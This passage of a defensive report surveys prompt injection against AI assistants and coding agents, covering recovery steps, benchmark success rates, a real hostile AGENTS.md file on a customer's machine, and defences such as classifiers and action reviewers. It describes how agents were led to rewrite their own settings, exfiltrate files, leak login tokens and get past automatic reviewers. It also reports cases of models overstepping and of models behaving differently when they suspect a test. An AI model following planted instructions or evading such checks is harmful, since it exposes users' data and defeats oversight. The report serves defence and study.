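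Even complete records may not show why the model acted. OpenClaw doesn't store the exact context the model read, and some model providers release only summaries of their models' reasoning. An investigator may be able to show that the assistant ran a command after reading a document, but not prove that the document was the cause.

### MITRE's attack stages and mitigations

MITRE's February 2026 investigation of OpenClaw gives defenders standard names for most of these actions, although it didn't include Zenity Labs' demonstration. The table pairs each action with the closest technique and the main mitigations MITRE listed.

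| Action | MITRE stage and technique | Mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant follows an instruction in a document | Execution: indirect prompt injection | Guardrails, and limits on tool use with untrusted data |
| It adds the attacker's chat connection | Defense evasion: modify AI agent configuration | Still under investigation |
| It keeps planted instructions in its context | Persistence: AI agent context poisoning | Logging, memory hardening, separation of components and tighter permissions |
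| It sends files to the attacker | Exfiltration: exfiltration via AI agent tool | Human approval, guardrails and limits on tool use with untrusted data |
| It deletes the originals | Impact: data destruction via AI agent tool invocation | Human approval, tool permissions and guardrails |

MITRE also listed mitigations for malicious links and for escape to host (breaking out of a sandbox or container) as still under investigation. Zenity Labs needed neither technique. The missing entry for configuration changes matters more, because the researchers used such a change to get their private channel to the assistant.

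MITRE's table covers techniques specific to OpenClaw, so it has no row for the Windows scheduled task or the separate remote-control program. A defender who used only this table as a checklist could remove the attacker from the assistant but leave them on the computer. The table also deals mostly with prevention and gives no recovery steps.

### Recovering from an attack

No company or national agency appears to have published a tested procedure for removing an attacker from a hijacked personal assistant. The six agencies advise organizations to develop and test their own. Microsoft wrote in a separate article that incident response for AI "is not a solved problem."

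OpenClaw's *Operator incident response* tells users to contain the incident, replace credentials, check logs and settings, and collect information for a report. It has no steps for restoring instruction files, finding separate programs or rebuilding the computer. A fuller recovery can combine OpenClaw's steps with Microsoft's advice and what researchers have learned from the attacks.

#### 1. Isolate the machine

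Responders should disconnect the computer from the network and stop the assistant. Stopping only the assistant would leave any separate malicious program connected to the attacker. Microsoft recommends containing the attack first because the harm may continue during the investigation. Responders should usually leave the computer on until they have captured its memory, since some malicious programs leave little on the disk.

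Responders shouldn't rely on the assistant to explain what happened, because it may still be following the attacker's instructions.

#### 2. Preserve the logs

Next, responders should copy the disk, or at least OpenClaw's folder, its runtime logs and the EDR records. Later steps will overwrite planted text and settings that could show when the attack began and what the attacker did.

They should do this before restarting OpenClaw, because a restart could delete the older runtime logs. The developers' guide puts replacing credentials before checking the logs, and some credential changes require a restart. Following the guide in order could therefore destroy evidence if the current version still deletes logs at startup.

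Copying a disk can take hours, and stolen credentials may work the whole time. If possible, a second person should use a clean computer to start revoking them.

#### 3. Revoke every credential the assistant could read

Disconnecting the computer doesn't stop an attacker from using copied credentials elsewhere. The attacker may have copied every key at once, as McCauley and colleagues did, so replacing only the keys that show signs of misuse isn't enough.

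OpenClaw's guide covers login details for OpenClaw and for connected chat and model services. But an assistant with system access may also have been able to read passwords saved in the browser and keys for other computers. Microsoft's *Reconstructing AI activity investigations* (2026) describes how companies that use Microsoft's services can find out which agents they have and what data those agents may access.

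Responders should also review which apps have permission to use the person's online accounts, since changing a password doesn't always cancel that permission. In Zenity Labs' attack, the Telegram token belonged to the attacker's bot, so the victim couldn't revoke it and could only remove it from OpenClaw's settings. Responders shouldn't put new credentials on the affected computer until it is clean.

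#### 4. Restore the persistent state from a known good copy

If planted instructions remain, the assistant may follow them again with its new credentials. Microsoft notes that a backup of OpenClaw's workspace folder preserves the assistant's working state without its credentials. A backup of the whole OpenClaw folder also includes tokens, which makes it riskier to keep and restore.

Restoring only the workspace isn't enough. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw kept its chat connections, approved senders and scheduled jobs outside that folder, so the attacker's Telegram connection would remain. It's safer to set up all three again by hand.

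It may be hard to tell which copy of the memory is good, because it has to come from before the first planted text, and that text could have been planted weeks before anyone noticed a problem. The saved logs may help date the attack, but there doesn't seem to be a tested method for separating false memories from real ones. If the date is uncertain, the safest choice is to start with an empty memory, although this erases everything the assistant has learned about its user.

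#### 5. Look for programs outside the assistant

A separate program or an operating system task, such as the one in Zenity Labs' attack, can undo the previous step, so the restored assistant should stay off until responders have checked scheduled tasks, startup programs, new user accounts and unfamiliar network connections.

Transcripts can show which programs the assistant downloaded, but not what those programs did afterwards. Responders therefore also need the EDR records and should check other computers the attacker could have reached.

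#### 6. Rebuild if in doubt

A search can miss an attacker's changes. Microsoft advises users to rebuild the environment immediately if OpenClaw behaves abnormally, because those changes may be subtle. Rebuilding is fairly easy on the disposable machine that Microsoft recommends for OpenClaw, but much more disruptive on an employee's main computer. Still, if an attacker has run commands outside a sandbox, wiping the computer and reinstalling its operating system is probably the sensible default.

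Files from the old installation can bring the problem back, so someone should read the assistant's instructions and memory before copying them to the new one. Microsoft also recommends monitoring an AI system for a period after any fix. Since a model doesn't always follow a planted instruction, a single normal session is weak evidence that the attacker is gone.

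## How often the attacks succeed in tests and what has been seen in real use

Published success rates for attacks on AI assistants range from 0% to more than 90%. Newer models resist injections better, but much of the variation comes from how researchers select attacks, how many attempts they allow (from one to several hundred), and what they count as a success. Success rates also don't measure how often users encounter attacks, and there is much less evidence about that.

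### Planting an instruction and acting on it

*AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, to write security tests for OpenClaw and similar assistants. For each test, the model generated an ordinary office task, an attack to go with it, and the necessary files and web pages, including working imitations of email and calendar services. Each successful attack cost less than $0.10 to produce. Attackers could use the same method instead of writing every hostile document by hand.

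The researchers assembled RedClaw-Bench, a benchmark of 330 cases, from the output. In 150 of them, an attacker tries to plant a harmful instruction or add-on in the assistant's persistent state, using only outside content such as an email or a web page. This is harder than in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, where Wang and colleagues could plant text through the owner's chat channel. Another 150 start with the harmful material already in place and test whether the assistant acts on it during a later task. The remaining 30 are ordinary injections that aim to do harm in the same session.

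The researchers ran these cases on seven harnesses with default settings, using GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro where the harness supported them. The table gives averages across models, in percent.

| Harness | Attacker's material planted | Harmful action with material in place | User's task completed in the planting tests | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 65.7 | 69.2 | 78.5 | All four |
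| Nanobot | 64.2 | 73.5 | 80.2 | All four |
| NemoClaw | 56.2 | 50.9 | 74.0 | All but Gemini |
| ZeroClaw | 26.3 | 35.8 | 72.2 | All four |
| SeClaw | 13.0 | 10.5 | 52.8 | All four |
| Codex | 65.0 | 65.0 | 61.7 | GPT-5.4 |
| Claude Code | 26.7 | 21.7 | 56.7 | Sonnet 4.5 |

NemoClaw, ZeroClaw and SeClaw are security-oriented alternatives to OpenClaw. SeClaw was the hardest to attack, but it completed only about half of the users' tasks. This may partly explain its low attack success rate, since an assistant that gets stuck early might never reach the hostile text.

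Li and colleagues conclude that SeClaw and ZeroClaw lose significant usefulness in exchange for their security. That seems too harsh on ZeroClaw. Attackers planted material in it less than half as often as in OpenClaw, and it completed nearly as many tasks in those tests. However, its protection depended heavily on the model. Attackers succeeded in planting material in 11% to 19% of cases with three of the models, but in 63% with DeepSeek.

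The two coding agents faced only 60 cases per stage, because the researchers limited those tests to instruction files and skills. On the same kinds of planting case, OpenClaw's rate was 55% with GPT-5.4 and about 47% with Sonnet 4.5. Codex therefore did somewhat worse than OpenClaw when both used GPT-5.4, while Claude Code did much better than OpenClaw when both used Sonnet 4.5. These differences suggest that the harness has a large effect, and that a coding agent from a large company isn't automatically safer than OpenClaw.

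In the AutoRedClaw tests, attackers got text into Claude Code's CLAUDE.md in 43% of 30 cases and into Codex's AGENTS.md in 77%. These files hold the coding agents' operating rules, which Gadgil and colleagues had struggled to rewrite in early trials. A stranger can therefore change those rules, at least with these models and with attacks that somebody has already checked.

On OpenClaw, SOUL.md was the easiest file to poison, with a 71% success rate across GPT-5.4, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini. But once planted, instructions in AGENTS.md were the most effective, leading to the harmful action in 78% of cases.

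### Why 65.7% isn't the everyday risk

RedClaw-Bench contains only attacks that succeeded when the researchers ran them on OpenClaw with DeepSeek. After 1,500 generated cases, 20.1% of the planting attacks had passed this test, as had 46.1% of the attacks that started with the material already in place.

Such a filter is reasonable because it removes broken cases, such as those where the attack is in a file that the task never requires. It also removes attacks that no assistant falls for, which can't be used to tell which assistants are better protected. But the resulting rates measure how weak an assistant is against proven attacks, so they don't mean that a typical hostile email has a two-in-three chance of changing OpenClaw's files.

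In the benchmark, 64.7% of the planting attacks succeeded against OpenClaw with GPT-5.4. If those attacks are typical of the 20.1% that passed the filter, roughly 13% or more of all the attacks DeepSeek generated would have succeeded. The real share would be higher, because some attacks that failed against DeepSeek would probably have worked against GPT-5.4, and because the total includes broken cases that could not have worked.

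The filter also makes DeepSeek look more vulnerable than the other models, because it selects attacks that worked on DeepSeek. Without DeepSeek, OpenClaw's average planting rate drops from 65.7% to 60.5%. In the final tests on OpenClaw, 81.3% of the planting attacks succeeded against DeepSeek. All of them had apparently worked on it before, so nearly a fifth failed on a second try with the same model and harness.

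### A competition that counted the failures

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which the security company Gray Swan invited people to attack 13 models for a share of $40,000. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

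The organizers designed 41 scenarios with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies, and based the published rates on 37 of them. In each scenario, participants wrote the text for one spot in an email, file, web page or similar source. They could see the conversation up to that point and knew which harmful action they had to cause. In nearly all scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the assistant's final reply also hid it from the user.

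Attacks succeeded most often against assistants that used tools such as email or shopping services (4.8% of attempts) and least often against coding agents (2.5%). A low success rate per attempt can still leave a model vulnerable in many scenarios. At least one attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all of them.

Attackers in the competition knew more about the victim's conversation than real attackers usually do, so Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on the models' vulnerability to single-turn attacks. But other features of the competition lowered the success rates. Half-finished ideas and beginners' attempts counted as failures, and so did attacks that caused the harmful action but left a sign of it in the reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, almost twice its official attack success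 rate. If the harmful action is installing a program, a suspicious reply may come too late to help the user.

The researchers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5% of the time against Opus 4.5, about five times the original rates. The increase came from the selection of attacks, since the models were the same. The filter in RedClaw-Bench probably raises success rates in a similar way.

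The reruns also showed that attacks developed on more resistant models often work on less resistant ones. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, an open model on which attacks succeeded far more often, worked on Opus 4.5. Switching models may therefore do little to stop an attack that a skilled person developed on the most resistant one.

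### Attacks that improve with feedback

In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) built imitations of more than 50 services, including Gmail, Slack and PayPal, and had an AI agent attack a stand-in assistant. The attacking agent could see whether each attempt had worked and revise it. After human review, the researchers tried the finished attacks on several widely used systems. Success rates for indirect attacks ranged from 25.2% on Claude Code to 55.7% on assistants built with Google's Agent Development Kit.

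These averages include attacks through a malicious tool or skill, which succeeded more often than attacks through content such as emails. The success rate for an attacker who can only send a message is therefore probably lower than the averages.

Assistants were also more vulnerable when they worked with Gmail, WhatsApp or calendars than with payment and shopping services, where they often ignored even obvious injections. Mail and calendars are also the easiest places for a stranger to put text. In one test, messages in a Slack channel led an assistant to download malware, which then ran on the user's simulated computer.

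Chen and colleagues also found that assistants built with Google's kit or OpenAI's Agents SDK often carried out a harmful action and then refused to do it. They suggest that these systems request several tool calls at once, leaving the model little chance to consider each one. A user who saw only the refusal might think the assistant had stopped the attack.

### Why an older benchmark gives rates near zero

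According to Li and colleagues, attacks on GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.5 succeed at most 1% of the time on AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024. When the same two models ran on OpenClaw, 64.7% and 62.0% of the RedClaw-Bench planting attacks succeeded, respectively.

One reason is that AgentDojo's attacks are fixed, and AI companies have had two years to train models to resist attacks of this kind. Chen and colleagues add that AgentDojo attaches the harmful instruction to the end of a tool's output. The instruction has little to do with the surrounding text, so a current model can easily recognize it. RedClaw-Bench's generator had to fit each attack into a document that the task needed.

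The attacker's goal also differs. AgentDojo's attacks are meant to cause immediate harm, such as sending money, while a planting attack only needs to make the assistant save something. The 30 same-session cases in RedClaw-Bench give an idea of how much this matters. Attacks on Codex succeeded in 23.3% of these cases, compared with 65.0% of the planting cases. For Claude Code the difference was smaller, at 16.7% and 26.7%.

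Even these same-session rates are far above 1%, but they rest on only seven successes for Codex and five for Claude Code in 30 cases. Selection presumably explains much of the remaining gap. The tools may also contribute, because AgentDojo gives the model purpose-built functions, whereas the assistants in RedClaw-Bench use a command line and a browser. No test has varied these factors one at a time, so it is hard to say how much each contributes.

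Li and colleagues also compare their benchmark with DTap, where they report 40.0% for GPT-5.4 and 25.2% for Sonnet 4.5. Chen and colleagues published the same 25.2% figure for Claude Code, so the comparison may involve different harnesses as well as different attacks.

An attack success rate near zero on AgentDojo shows that a model resists well-known attacks, which early models often failed to do. But it is weak evidence that the model would resist attacks written for the specific task it is doing.

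### What AI companies report about newer models

Most of these studies used models from 2025 or early 2026. In their system cards, AI companies publish injection success rates for newer models, and the best of these rates are much lower than those in the studies.

In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, the security expert Schneier (2026) quotes Anthropic's results on a Gray Swan benchmark. Attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases with one attempt and in 2.0% within 15 attempts. Within 15 attempts, they also succeeded in 16.5% of cases against Muse Spark, the best model from another company, and in 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

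Google also used a Gray Swan benchmark for Gemini 4. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026) gives an attack success rate of 0.7% for the Argon version and 0% for Carbon, but not the number of attempts, so it is unclear whether to compare Argon's 0.7% with Opus 5's 0.2% or its 2.0%.

In OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection, the average attack success rates for the three GPT-5.6 models were 2.94% to 3.77%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. TechRepublic warns that these figures aren't the probability of a breach in real use. They also can't be compared with Sol's 20.0%, which comes from a test that used different attacks and allowed 15 attempts.

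The setting can make as much difference as the model. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded at least once in 78.6% of cases without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

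Coding and browser tests have given better results since then. The marketing firm Digital Applied (2026), citing the system card for Claude Fable 5, reports that an attacker who adapted across 200 attempts per coding scenario had a success rate of 0.41%, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8. The Decoder reported that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. The true rate could still be as high as about 3%, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval, and a different set of attacks might succeed more often.

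Two tests of Opus 4.5 show how much the choice of attacks matters. In the public competition, 0.5% of attempts succeeded. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a success rate about nine times as high, 4.7% for a single attempt, with "very strong" attacks, also from Gray Swan.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since released Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which may also be better at recognizing when they are being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and its sister model, Mythos 5.2, said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected a test. Anthropic said this makes it harder to predict how they will behave in the real world. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, notes that Astra also showed more signs of this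 awareness than its predecessor.

Injection tests could therefore make models look safer than they are, because a model that suspects a test may be warier of an odd sentence in an email than it would be on an ordinary workday. None of these reports measures the effect on injection results, and it could be small. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states, about its alignment tests, that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

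### From one hostile document to many

An attacker can send more than one document. If each has a probability *p* of succeeding, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the outcomes are independent, all *n* documents fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the probability that at least one succeeds is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each hostile document independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. At 0.2%, the single-attempt rate for Opus 5, the chance is about 18%.

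As with planted text that an assistant reloads, repeated attempts often aren't independent. If they were, Opus 4.5's 4.7% success rate for one attempt would rise to about 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. For Opus 5, the same calculation gives 3.0% within 15 attempts, but the measured rate was 2.0%.

The likely explanation is that success rates differ widely between cases. Suppose half of an assistant's tasks are safe from an attack and each attempt on the other half has a 2% chance of success. The average rate is 1%, but after 100 attempts on one task, the probability of at least one success is 0% for the safe half and 87% for the other. That averages about 43%, well below the 63% from the formula. The formula always gives too high an answer when it uses the average of rates that differ in this way.

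An attacker who learns from failures could shift the result in the other direction. In the competition, the number of successful attacks on each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. But attacks on a few models succeeded more often after several thousand attempts, possibly because participants had found a method that worked and were reusing it.

An attacker with many targets doesn't need to succeed against any particular one. If 10,000 assistants each read one hostile email and the success rate is 0.2%, the attacker can expect about 20 successes. This average holds even if the outcomes are not independent. But if every assistant runs the same model and reads the same email, the actual number could be far from 20, because the attack might work on most of them or on none.

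In all of these calculations, *n* is the number of hostile documents, not the number of documents the assistant reads. Someone whose assistant reads 100 emails a day might not receive a hostile one all year. Estimating the everyday risk requires knowing how common the attacks are, which laboratory tests can't measure.

### A hostile instruction file on a customer's computer

In October 2026, the company Forever Security reported an attack on one of its customers. Forever Security's software had stopped a coding agent from installing a malicious package called function-color from npm, a public library of JavaScript code. The company's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, by Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, describes what they found when they investigated.

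The package was already known. It belonged to a campaign that had gone unnoticed for about two years before researchers exposed it, and npm has since removed the package. Weizman and Samet were surprised that the agent's instruction to install it came from an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder. The file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines and targeted OpenAI's Codex, which loads such files at startup.

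In this case, an agent on a real user's machine tried to carry out a real attacker's instruction. It had a tool that could do the harm, and only a block outside the model prevented the installation.

Nobody knows how the file got there. Weizman and Samet point out that a web page can save a file to the Downloads folder without a click or approval, and can set its name and contents. Operating systems stop downloaded programs from running until the user agrees, but this protection doesn't apply to a text file. The researchers built a page that delivered the file this way, which shows that the method works but not that the attacker used it. The file could also have arrived in some other download, or another program could have put it there.

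The company blurs this distinction in its summary. It warns that a website can put such a file on an employee's computer and adds that Forever caught this "on a real customer’s machine." Forever caught the file and the attempted installation, but not a website delivering the file.

#### Reproducing the attack

The researchers tested the attacker's file on Codex in an isolated virtual machine. They opened Codex in the Downloads folder and gave it a task. Codex changed its own settings and then installed the package. Those settings apply to the whole computer, so every later Codex session would run the attacker's command in any project.

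Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* reports that the attack worked in more than 90% of attempts. Most attempts used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the malicious package only once.

The researchers found Anthropic's Claude Code much harder to fool, and the attack that worked on it was quite different. They wrote a separate file that led Claude Code to save a settings change, which sent its requests to the researchers' server instead of Anthropic's. The requests included the user's login token, which let the researchers take over the account. Claude Code made the change in about half of the tests.

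This attack could also lead to remote code execution. When the user next started Claude Code in the folder, the researchers' server could send responses in place of the model's, instructing Claude Code to run commands outside the sandbox. In about a fifth of the tests, the researchers ran code within the first session.

The attacks had different authors and goals, so the two rates don't show that Codex is almost twice as vulnerable as Claude Code. Both rates also come from particular attacks that the researchers knew could work, so they are more like the RedClaw-Bench results than the competition results. In RedClaw-Bench, Codex acted on harmful text in AGENTS.md in 63% of 30 different cases.

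#### Who is exposed

The attack does nothing until the user starts a coding agent in the Downloads folder. Codex also has to trust the folder, which it does once the user has worked there. Forever's claim that nobody has to click anything or make a mistake is fair for the file's arrival, but the agent reads the file only because the user started the agent in that folder. This makes it a case of incidental reading rather than a fully automatic attack.

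Starting a coding agent in the Downloads folder may be fairly common, since people download files and then want help with them. Forever Security says about half of its customers do this. But in its summary for managers, it claims only that half of the companies it measured had employees who use coding agents at all. If its customers are companies, one employee could be enough for a company to count, so the share of people at risk may be much lower.

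Forever also found that about a quarter of agent sessions open a real browser. An agent could visit the page that delivers the file while nobody is watching, and a later session could follow the file's instructions. Forever sells software that monitors agents, so it has an interest in making this risk look large. Still, the blocked installation is stronger evidence than another demonstration, because someone other than a researcher wrote the file.

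### Other signs of real attacks

OpenClaw users have also encountered malicious skills. Li and colleagues cite research by the security company Snyk on ClawHub, a public collection of OpenClaw add-ons. Some skills there disguised stealing login details or installing malware as routine setup steps. According to Li and colleagues, such skills have led to significant credential leaks.

These attacks weren't zero-click, since the user had to install the skill, but they show that criminals already write instructions for AI assistants.

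Most of the other publicly known attacks, including EchoLeak and those by Zenity Labs and HiddenLayer, are demonstrations by researchers. Chen and colleagues describe a growing number of real incidents in which attackers got agents to leak keys, delete data or make payments. The number of incidents alone doesn't show the risk to an individual user, which also depends on how many assistants were exposed.

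Forever's figures on the Downloads folder show how many customers an attacker could reach by that route, but not how many have received a hostile file. To measure prevalence, someone would have to count the hostile items in a large sample of the content that assistants read, and find out how often the assistants followed the instructions in them. Email providers and the companies that run cloud assistants are best placed to do this. For an assistant on a user's own computer, the count would depend on software like Forever's, and would miss any attack that the software didn't recognize.

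## Defences that depend on recognising the attack

Most protections in current assistants depend on recognising an attack before it does harm. The model may detect that an instruction in a document comes from a stranger. A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, may flag the document before the model reads it. If both miss the attack, a person or a second model may still detect that the assistant is about to do something wrong.

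| Defense | What goes in | What comes out | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model | Everything in the context | A reply or tool request | Some refusals of harmless work | The attack is unfamiliar or fits the task |
| Marking outside text | Text from a tool | The same text with labels | A few extra words | The model disregards the label, or one route has no labels |
| Content classifier | Text from a tool | Pass, warn or discard | A short delay, and lost data if it discards text | The text looks like ordinary business |
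| Review of each action | The proposed action, usually with the user's request | Allow, block or ask | Delays, interruptions and wrongly blocked actions | The reviewer misjudges what the action does or whether the user wanted it |

### Training the model to resist

OpenAI trains its models to rank instructions by source. System messages come first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's, and finally any text from tools. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes practice conversations in which a lower-ranked message is written to make the model break a higher-ranked rule, such as answering only yes or no. A short script checks the reply, and the model gets a reward if the reply follows the rule.

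This training raised GPT-5 Mini's score from 76% to 91% on one benchmark test of whether it puts the developer's instructions above the user's. Models can also learn to earn such rewards by refusing harmless requests. OpenAI designed the tasks to prevent this and reported no loss of capability, although the trained model's win rate in chat against the older o1 fell from 71% to 66%.

Ranking helps least when the stranger's instruction doesn't conflict with anything, as with the fake registration program for conference attendees.

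Companies therefore also train their models on realistic attacks. Anthropic puts injections into simulated web content and rewards Claude for refusing to follow them. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model built to write attacks. OpenAI rewarded GPT-Red when an attack worked, and rewarded the models it attacked when they resisted and still finished the user's task. On copies of the scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' public competition, GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human attackers.

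OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 and continued this approach with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reports that resistance to indirect injection in its own tests rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra, so about one eighteenth as many attacks succeeded. But the tests also rely on GPT-Red, so they may overstate how well Astra resists attacks from other sources.

A larger collection of training attacks can produce a weaker defence. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, by researchers at three universities. One attack program produced 7,132 working attacks and another produced 4,282. The researchers retrained a separate copy of the model on each collection, then tried three new attacks on 40 tasks where they knew the original model was weak. The most effective attack hijacked the model trained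 on the larger collection in 19 tasks and the model trained on the smaller one in 11. The larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of four setups. The researchers suspect that it consisted mostly of a few tricks in different words.

The researchers also warn that models hardened by standard methods can learn to give up whenever data looks suspicious, which stops both the attack and the user's task.

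### Marking outside text as untrusted

The harness can put labels around outside text, as OpenClaw does with web pages. This adds almost no overhead, but it works only if the model treats the labelled text as untrusted and the developers haven't missed a route by which outside text reaches it, as they had with the contact names in Imperva's attack.

Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from the rest. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to Spotlighting and 11 other defences. The attacks got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the papers introducing most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

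### Screening content with a classifier

A content classifier checks what a tool returns before the assistant's model reads it. Some classifiers discard anything suspicious, including information the assistant needs. In one test in the university study, an assistant protected by PromptGuard, a classifier of this kind, finished the user's task only 16% of the time while under attack.

Claude Code takes a milder approach. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a classifier adds a warning to suspicious text and reminds the model what the user asked for. The assistant keeps the data, but the model that the attacker is trying to fool still decides how to respond to it.

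Classifiers have trouble detecting attacks that resemble normal correspondence, such as the EchoLeak email that got past Microsoft's filter. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says that such systems usually miss fully developed attacks. It compares the problem to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. In a 2025 example, an email that looked like a routine follow-up about restructuring got ChatGPT to follow its instructions in half of the tests.

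The benefit also depends on the attacks used in the test. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that its browser safeguards, mainly content classifiers, cut the attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%. The company later tested the same model with stronger attacks from professional testers. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, these succeeded 17.6% of the time without safeguards and 16.7% with the best safeguards available in November 2025. The safeguards therefore stopped most of the otherwise successful attacks in the first test but very few in the second, although the tests also differed in other ways.

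### Automatic review of each action

A second model can check what the assistant is about to do, whatever the assistant has read. In August 2026, Anthropic began making this the default in Claude Code, under the name "auto mode". The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the assistant's tool requests. Anthropic removes the documents the assistant has read, so an attacker's text can't reach the reviewer directly. Anthropic also removes the assistant's explanations, because a hijacked assistant might argue for the harmful action. Without this material, the reviewer can't always check where a detail in a request came from.

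Some actions skip the review, including reading files and editing files inside the project folder. The exemption for edits could be a weakness if it covers persistent instruction files such as CLAUDE.md.

For the remaining actions, the reviewer first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with a bias towards blocking. If the decision is to block, it reviews the action again, reasoning more carefully. Anthropic's published test results show the benefits and drawbacks of this second review.

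| Test | Quick decision only | With second look |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions allowed, in 52 real cases where Claude had overstepped | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data thefts allowed, out of 1,000 artificial cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. These cases were also Claude's own mistakes, not injections. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action.

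Wrongly blocking an action usually causes little disruption, because the assistant receives the reason for the block and tries another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user.

Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, shared successful attacks with Anthropic. Anthropic then gave the reviewer more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public, and the miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

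In July 2026, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, reported that an attacker could mislead the automatic reviewers in both Claude Code and Codex into letting malicious code run. Its researchers concluded that organizations shouldn't use AI agents in sensitive areas such as cyber defense. Eljan Mahammadli of the company Polygraf AI disagreed in the Infosecurity Magazine article *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*. He blamed setups in which one process handles untrusted data, runs commands and can reach sensitive systems, with only a classifier as protection.

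### Human approval

An approval prompt protects the user only if it shows what will really happen and the user pays attention to it.

Approval prompts often show the text of a command, which may reveal little about its effects. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* describes an attack through a software project that contained no malicious code. The agent followed the project's setup steps, which fetched the attacker's commands from the internet and ran them, so reading the whole project beforehand wouldn't have revealed those commands. Mozilla's researchers recommend that agents show what a command will execute. This may be impossible before the download, but a prompt could at least warn that the command will run code from the internet.

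Other things the user sees can also be misleading. In an attack on the coding assistant Cursor, a web page showed the developer a harmless-looking setup button that hid a command for the agent. The agent asked to run the command, and the developer could approve it with a single keypress. Cursor fixed the flaw in October 2026.

If ChatGPT detects that the assistant is about to send information from the conversation to a third party, it either blocks the transfer or shows the user that information and asks for confirmation. This prompt is more informative than a request to approve a long command, which few people can judge. Most people can judge whether they want to share a particular piece of text.

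#### How often people catch a dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so this rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. To find out how users respond to a harmful command, Anthropic gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task in which one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers didn't know the study was about approvals.

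Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, while the automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused only six commands that the reviewer allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943, hardly more than the reviewer alone.

The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people stop reading prompts because they see so many.

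Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that its reviewer works better than people. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. But the gap is so large that these limitations probably don't explain all of it.

People may do better with fewer, clearer questions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, although some of those rejections may be about quality rather than safety. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes a reviewer that compares each important action with the user's request and the steps so far. It asks for confirmation only before actions with a large effect, but does so even if the user has chosen "Always allow" for that tool or website.

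### The dispute over "trust this folder"

Some coding tools ask the developer whether to trust a project folder before they work in it. In 2026, Gal Weizman of Forever Security found that a file in a malicious project could read the rest of the disk, including stored login keys, through the built-in browsers of Claude Desktop and Microsoft's VS Code. The developer had to click a link to the file.

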